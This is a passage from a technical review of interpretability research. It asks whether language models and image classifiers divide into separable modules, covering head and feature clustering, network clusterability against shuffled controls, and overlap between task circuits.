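where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C is zero if the later head can't read anything the earlier one writes. A head reads through its queries, its keys and its values (the content it copies), so each pair of heads has three possible edges.

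Nearly half of these edges are significantly stronger than chance, which is too many for a useful map. Wang compared each edge with others of the same type that span the same number of layers, and kept the 1,051 of 28,512 candidates that stood out. All of them run from an earlier layer to a later one. Wang then dropped the direction, joining two heads with an undirected link whose weight, from 1 to 3, is the number of edges kept between them.

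Louvain divided the 133 heads in the largest connected part of this graph into five communities, with a modularity of 0.283. The division was fairly stable across ten random seeds. The adjusted Rand index between the first division and the others averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67. It is hard to judge whether 0.283 is high, because Wang doesn't report modularity for rewired graphs with the same layers. Every community spans at least eight of the twelve layers, so Louvain didn't divide the model into bands by depth.

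One community of 30 heads contains all five heads that Wang identified as induction heads from their behaviour. To test the community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Normally the loss falls from 12.61 on the first 128 tokens to 0.21 on the copy. When Wang fixed all 30 heads at their average output, the loss on the copy was 11.76, almost as high as on the first 128 tokens.

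| Heads removed | Number | Copying removed | Median of matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The comparison of 94.7% with 1.9% looks stronger than it is. Wang chose the community because it contains the five induction heads, which alone remove 60.8% of copying, so any group that includes them will remove far more than random heads. The other 25 heads in the community remove 72.9%, which is much better evidence that clustering found something new, because none of them had been identified as an induction head.

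The 25 heads also show strong synergy. The previous-token head gives later heads information about the preceding token, and it is the strongest writer to the keys of all five induction heads. Removing this head alone reduces copying by 1.9%, and removing the other 24 reduces it by 13.5%, but removing all 25 reduces it by 72.9%. Some of the 24 are probably backups for the previous-token head. The effect of removing only the 24 is unremarkable, since removing one of their five random control sets reduced copying by 36.1%.

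Wang ablated only one of the five communities, so the study shows that one community matters for one ability. It didn't test whether that community is sufficient for the ability. Removing the community also raised the loss on natural text by 0.51, so the damage isn't limited to copying random tokens, although natural text involves some copying too.

### Larger models and harder controls

Wang repeated the experiment in five more models. The table includes two kinds of control, one matched to the community by layer and one drawn only from heads outside it. (For GPT-2 small, the layer-matched figure is from a new random draw.)

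| Model | Heads in community | Induction heads alone | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
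| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The most impressive result is in GPT-2 medium, where removing the community almost eliminates copying even though the five induction heads hardly matter. The controls have almost no effect. The GPT-Neo result is uninformative because random heads did nearly as much damage, and Wang doesn't count it as evidence.

The results for Pythia 2.8B are harder to interpret. The layer-matched controls removed 90.5% of copying, but half of their heads came from the community. The outside controls avoided this overlap and removed only 2.9%, but they weren't matched by layer. The community also contains 43% of the model's heads, which is a lot for a module.

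A directed rerun would be easy because the 1,051 edges in GPT-2 small already have directions, and building the whole map takes 15 seconds on one graphics card. Directed modularity may not be the best choice, since it favours groups that mostly send or mostly receive. In this graph, heads in the first two layers tend to send to many others and later heads tend to receive, so directed modularity could put heads that work together in different groups. The layered null model would be a fairer test.

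Role-based clustering would probably change the groups more. It could separate the previous-token head from the induction heads it writes to, which would bring the groups closer to those in a supernode diagram. It could also treat the three kinds of edge separately, whereas the graph currently uses the same link for a head that affects where a later head attends and a head that supplies the content to copy. But smaller groups might do worse on the ablation test, because copying needs both the previous-token head and the induction heads.

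### Features that are active on the same tokens

Deng and colleagues looked for groups of features that represent concepts, such as China, and relations, such as "capital city". They used learned features of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 per layer, and kept the five most active at each token of a prompt. They drew an edge from one feature to another in the next layer if the two features' activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then removed features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text and took the weakly connected components as their groups, so two features are in the same group if a path joins them, regardless of the direction of its edges.

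For most prompts, only two or three components had a large effect when ablated. On a question about China's capital, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, it favoured the capitals of other countries, with "Madrid" at 39%, followed by "Warsaw", "Rome" and "Paris". Without the "capital city" component, the probability of "Beijing" fell to 6.4% and that of "China" rose to 6.7%.

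The more demanding test was to ablate one component and amplify another. With the China component ablated and the Nigeria component amplified, the model answered "English" when asked for China's language. The table shows how often such swaps gave the intended answer.

| What was swapped | Country facts | Translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
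| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

General damage to the model can't easily explain the success on country facts, because it wouldn't produce the right currency for the wrong country. The method worked much less well for verbs. Relation swaps never succeeded when the target was a synonym, an antonym or a past tense.

On the country facts, Deng and colleagues also swapped only the most influential feature for each concept and relation. This worked 83% of the time for concepts or relations alone, and 75% for both together. The rest of the group therefore adds something, but one feature accounts for most of the effect. A random group of the same size, drawn from the same layers, would also have been a useful control.

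Ablating the country components left accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translation. Ablating the verb components had a less specific effect, lowering accuracy on country facts to 73%.

These success rates apply to components that the researchers selected by hand. For country facts, they picked the components whose ablation changed the answers in the most sensible way, and for the other tasks they combined several. They also tuned how strongly to amplify them. The swaps were only a partial test on new prompts, because they used differently worded questions but the same countries, words and verbs. The study shows that some of the components the method returns are good, but it doesn't show that a typical component is a module.

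### Why the arrows add little

The direction of the arrows in this graph comes only from the layer labels, because correlation, like any measure of co-activation, has no direction. A high correlation is also not strong evidence that one feature influences another. Two features that are each active only on the word "China" have a correlation of 1, whatever their effects. The residual stream also carries information from layer to layer, so features in successive layers may be responding to the same signal. The China component may therefore be little more than a list of features that are active on that word.

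Using direction in the grouping step wouldn't help. The directed alternative to a weakly connected component is a strongly connected one, where every node can reach every other along the arrows. A feed-forward graph has no cycles, so each feature would form its own component. A useful rerun would cluster attributions instead of correlations. It could split a component in which two unrelated features happen to share a neighbour. It could also show whether the concept and relation components influence each other or contribute to the answer separately, as the Texas and "say a capital" supernodes mostly do in Claude.

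Deng and colleagues also tried their method on transcoder features, the usual nodes in attribution graphs. They found components with a causal effect for only 7 of the 11 words in the translation task, and swaps between languages worked 27% of the time. For some prompts, they could ablate nearly all the most active features without changing the answer. They suspect that the transcoders' errors carried much of the relevant information. If so, no method of clustering the features, directed or not, would have recovered it.

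## Whether language models divide into separable parts

A clustering algorithm returns groups even if a model has no separable parts. The neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues found accounted for at least one layer on only about a tenth of prompts. Better methods might find groups behind the predictions on the other prompts, or no such groups may exist.

### Trained networks and their shuffles

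An early test of whether there is anything to find used image classifiers. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, drew each trained network as an undirected graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights between neighbouring layers as edges. They divided the graph into 12 groups with ordinary spectral clustering and scored the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

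n-cut = Σ (weight of the edges leaving a group) / (total edge weight at the group's neurons)

The n-cut adds up the share of each group's edge weight that crosses the group's boundary. Dividing it by 12, the number of groups, gives the average share, so a lower n-cut means the groups are more separable.

Any uneven set of weights produces some clusters, so each network was compared with 50 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. The copies contain no edges that the network's architecture rules out, which makes them a better null model than the standard ones for modularity. Shuffling doesn't preserve each neuron's total weight, though, so a few neurons with unusually large totals could explain part of any difference.

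The table shows how often a network had a lower n-cut than all 50 copies. Each network counts twice, once before and once after pruning 90% of its weights. Some networks were trained with a penalty on the absolute values of their weights (L1) or on the squares of their weights (L2).

| Network and images | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layered networks, digits and clothing | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
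| Small convolutional networks, digits and clothing | 3 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Larger convolutional networks, photographs | 5 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 20 |

The zeros for L1 may be due more to the null than to the networks. An L1 penalty leaves few large weights, and shuffling them probably leaves some small groups of neurons almost disconnected, which gives the shuffled copies a very low n-cut. Filan and colleagues saw such groups in some networks trained with L2, and retrained those networks.

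They also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffled copies, and the sixth had a lower n-cut than 99 of its 100 copies.

The differences are reliable but mostly small. In pruned digit classifiers trained without dropout, 74% of an average group's edge weight crossed its boundary, compared with 77% in the copies. Dropout lowered the figure to 70%. In ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet networks, the figure was 34.4%, compared with 34.9% in the copies. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls its networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It also found that, of ten networks trained without dropout on small photographs, only one was more clusterable than all its copies, while five were less clusterable than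 all of theirs.

With two groups instead of 12, none of 40 pruned networks divided more cleanly than its shuffled copies. The best way to split a layered network in two is probably to cut it between layers, and shuffling within layers doesn't change the total weight crossing such a cut. If so, this is the same tendency to group by depth that affects modularity and the leading eigenvectors.

The evidence that the clusters do separate jobs is mixed. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of images side by side. When the answer was the sum of the two digits or class numbers, which should encourage separate processing of each half, the networks were more clusterable than their copies in 20 of 20 checks. When both halves showed the same class, they were more clusterable in 13 of 20. But networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines were no more clusterable than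 networks trained on the lines alone, although a mixture should also encourage separate parts. All ten networks that memorised random labels for random images, a task with no natural parts, were also more clusterable than their copies.

Separability is easy to add, at least in small networks. Filan and colleagues gave each neuron one of ten tags before training and strengthened the initial weights between neurons with the same tag. In the digit classifiers, only 48% of an average group's edge weight crossed its boundary after training and pruning, and accuracy barely changed. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks.

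All of these networks classify images or random noise, or fit simple formulas. Wang's graph of attention heads in GPT-2 small still lacks such a comparison and would be a good place to make one.

### Do similar tasks share a circuit?

If a language model has a part for grammar, different grammar tasks should use it, and tasks that need no grammar shouldn't. Hanna and colleagues tested a version of this idea from neuroscience, where some researchers argue, and others dispute, that the brain regions that respond to language are distinct from those for mathematics or reasoning. For language models, the corresponding distinction is between formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and functional tasks, such as recalling a capital or tracking which object is in which box.

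Hanna and colleagues found circuits for five tasks of each kind in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance, typically between 0.7% and 3% of all edges. They compared circuits by their shared edges, using the Jaccard index, and by cross-task faithfulness, the share of the model's performance on one task that another task's circuit recovers.

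| Pair of tasks | Median Jaccard index | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Shared edges give almost no support for a separate grammar part. Cross-task faithfulness gives more, because grouping tasks by which circuits can perform them puts all five formal tasks together. The grouping is even clearer when circuits consist of whole nodes instead of edges. But a typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of performance on another formal task, so the formal circuits are at most a loose family of mechanisms.

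An index of 0.11 is low, but two random circuits that each contain 2% of the edges would have an index of only about 0.01. Even the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are nearly the same task, have an index of only 0.43. Some of the difference between circuits is probably noise, since Méloux and colleagues found that even repeated searches for a single task's circuit give different results.

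Every circuit included every MLP block, and most of the edges common to all the circuits run between MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues call this a backbone. Removing it at least halved the circuits but lowered the median index only from 0.11 to 0.10. The removed part must have contained more edges than those common to all the circuits, because two circuits that share half their edges would have an index of at least 1/3.

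The backbone is a problem for any method that treats a whole MLP block as one node and assigns it to one group. But two tasks could use different neurons in the same block. When Hanna and colleagues scored the individual numbers in each component's output, nearly all pairs of tasks had low overlap. Some of the sharing therefore comes from treating whole components as single nodes.

### One task can hide several mechanisms

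Comparing tasks assumes that each task has one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the usual tests wouldn't reveal a second one. They mixed sums such as "10 + 50 =" with questions about which object is in which box, then searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the model's edges.

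| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture is mostly the two separate circuits added together, even though it looks like an excellent explanation of both tasks. Of its edges, 15% appear only in the circuit for sums, 55% only in the circuit for boxes, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A community could likewise pass a sufficiency test while containing two mechanisms.

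The two circuits share many edges (28%), yet neither can do the other's task, so partial overlap between circuits isn't enough for them to share an ability.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within ordinary tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of item, such as two names or three, and tested whether the circuit for one variant works on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models.

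| Task | Works both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient of an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Naming the object in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs work both ways. Three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, though, so the totals mostly reflect that task. When a pair works in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap. A flat division into groups can't represent a mechanism inside a larger one, although a hierarchy could.

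The mechanisms also don't seem to have sharp borders. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in the list has a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. Circuits for neighbouring positions have a Jaccard index between 0.60 and 0.76, and the index falls steadily as the positions get further apart, reaching 0.41 for the first and eighth. An algorithm could divide this sequence into two groups or four, and the overlaps would give no reason to prefer either.

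Rai and colleagues' remedy is to cluster prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they list the edges that carry 99% of the attribution, compress these lists to 20 numbers each, and run k-means. In mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The method also mostly separated the two variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit works on the other. In four of those seven, the new circuits clearly divided the variants between them, and in a fifth they did so weakly. Random splits of the prompts did this in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random splitting.

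The same step would make sense before averaging attribution graphs. Otherwise, the average can contain paths that combine parts of different mechanisms, and a clustering algorithm may return a group that the model does not use on any single prompt.

### Searching for a vocabulary of parts

Overlap between circuits would be easier to explain if models reused a limited set of parts. *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) looks for such a set. For each task, its method, ModCirc, keeps the ten nodes in every layer with the largest estimated effect on the answer. It then finds subgraphs that appear in at least two tasks and divides them into smaller connected parts, using a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A language model labels each part based on the words that activate it most.

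The parts were tested on four new tasks in a medical version of Llama. Reusability, the share of tasks whose circuits contain a given part, was between 0.32 and 0.37, compared with at most 0.21 for other ways of choosing parts. So the method finds parts that recur, but a typical part is missing from about two thirds of the circuits.

The results are less encouraging for consistency, the largest share of tasks in which a part gets the same description. ModCirc's parts scored between 0.26 and 0.40, compared with 0.26 to 0.37 for groups built around randomly chosen nodes. A vocabulary needs parts that keep their meaning from task to task, and by this measure ModCirc's parts do so about as often as random groups. But the descriptions come from activation patterns, so they may miss a function that stays the same across tasks.

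In GPT-2 small, ModCirc recovered 23 of the 25 components in the known circuit for naming a recipient. High recall may be easy to achieve here, because the model has only 12 attention heads per layer and the method starts with ten nodes from each layer. ModCirc grouped two of the heads that copy the right name with one that suppresses the repeated name, and grouped another copying head with three backup heads. These groups don't match the known roles very well. The main results include no ablation of a group, so by the standard used here the groups are communities, not modules.

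### Parts for skills and parts for topics

Two studies looked for parts responsible for much broader abilities. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, clustered weight matrices in Llama and two related models. They pruned each model separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They also used ChatGPT to list the skills each question requires, such as planning or working memory. They then linked matrices strongly if they matter for the same skills, and used Louvain to group the matrices by these links.

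The resulting communities had different mixtures of skills, but the skills didn't group into the categories that psychologists use, such as memory or social cognition. To see whether the communities matter for learning, Bhandari and colleagues trained only the matrices in the community that best matched a set of skills. This changed the weights more than training a random set of the same size did, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and training all the matrices worked best.

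This intervention doesn't test whether particular matrices are necessary for a skill. A model may be able to learn a skill in many places even if it currently performs the skill in one. The nodes are also very coarse, because each matrix contains millions of weights and probably contributes to many mechanisms. The result gives reason to doubt that skills occupy separate matrices but leaves open whether they use separate neurons.

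In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded how active every MLP neuron in three Qwen2.5 models was on thousands of prompts about topics such as coding, mathematics and translation. Their algorithm clusters neurons and prompts together. It moves one neuron or prompt at a time to make neurons as active as possible on the prompts in their group, while keeping the groups similar in size.

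The groups have sensible labels. With ten groups, one covers programming, and with 20, the programming group splits into narrower groups such as debugging. A simple classifier that saw only the average activity of ten groups in the 7-billion-parameter model identified a prompt's topic correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing and 73.4% using groups from the best ordinary clustering method.

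Yu and colleagues didn't ablate the groups, so their results show which neurons are active on a topic, not which ones the model needs. In Shilov and colleagues' study, activation alone was a poor guide to whether a neuron was needed. Yu and colleagues' method also requires every neuron to belong to exactly one group, so it can't show that the groups are separate. They do this to simplify the problem, and acknowledge that earlier work found considerable overlap between sets of neurons for different functions.

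### Reusable parts or overlapping mechanisms

These results fit two accounts of how a model works. Its circuits may overlap because they share parts that always do the same job. Or the same units may do different jobs in different circuits, in which case putting each unit in one group will misdescribe at least one of those circuits.

Low cross-task faithfulness doesn't count against reusable parts, because a circuit that has nine of the ten parts a task needs may still fail completely. There is also direct evidence of reuse. The circuit for naming a recipient contains induction heads, which also continue repeated sequences. Hanna and colleagues also cite Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that GPT-2 medium uses many of the same mechanisms to name a recipient and to name an object's colour.

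Mechanisms that overlap can still be divided into disjoint groups of units. Suppose two mechanisms have ten units each and share four. Their units form three groups: six used only by the first mechanism, six used only by the second, and four used by both. But the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each added mechanism, so ten mechanisms allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. If most units fall into a few dozen of these groups, the model has reusable parts. If they are scattered over hundreds, the groups will be too small to explain much. Researchers could count the groups in existing sets of circuits and compare the result with random circuits of the same sizes and layers.

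They would also have to check that a shared group does one job. Swapping its activations between two tasks, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, would be a good test. If the four shared units represent a person's name in both tasks, replacing their activations with those for a different name should change both answers in the expected way.

If models consist of reusable parts, methods that assign every node to one group can work, but researchers need to judge the groups differently. Removing a shared part harms performance on several tasks, so the part would fail a specificity test that allows harm to only one. In a fairer test, researchers would predict in advance every task that depends on the part. Density methods may attach a shared part to whichever pathway it has the strongest links with, as they attach Austin to one of the two pathways in the toy circuit. Grouping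 by role is more likely to keep the shared part separate.

If the same units do different jobs, a method that puts each unit in only one group will give results that depend on the prompts. In the example with ten units each, the method may put all four shared units in the group for the mechanism that appears more often in the data. The other group then has only six of the ten units it needs, so it could pass a necessity test and fail a sufficiency test. Methods that allow overlap, such as Infomap with state nodes and the edge clustering of Cionca and colleagues, avoid this problem. Clustering one prompt at a time also helps, because a unit then has only one activation and one set of edges.

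When the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, a model's parts seem to overlap rather than separate, since all of Hanna and colleagues' circuits pass through every MLP block. The case for overlap is weaker for smaller units, because two mechanisms that share a neuron may use different learned features. A model that can't be divided by neuron could therefore still be divided by feature.
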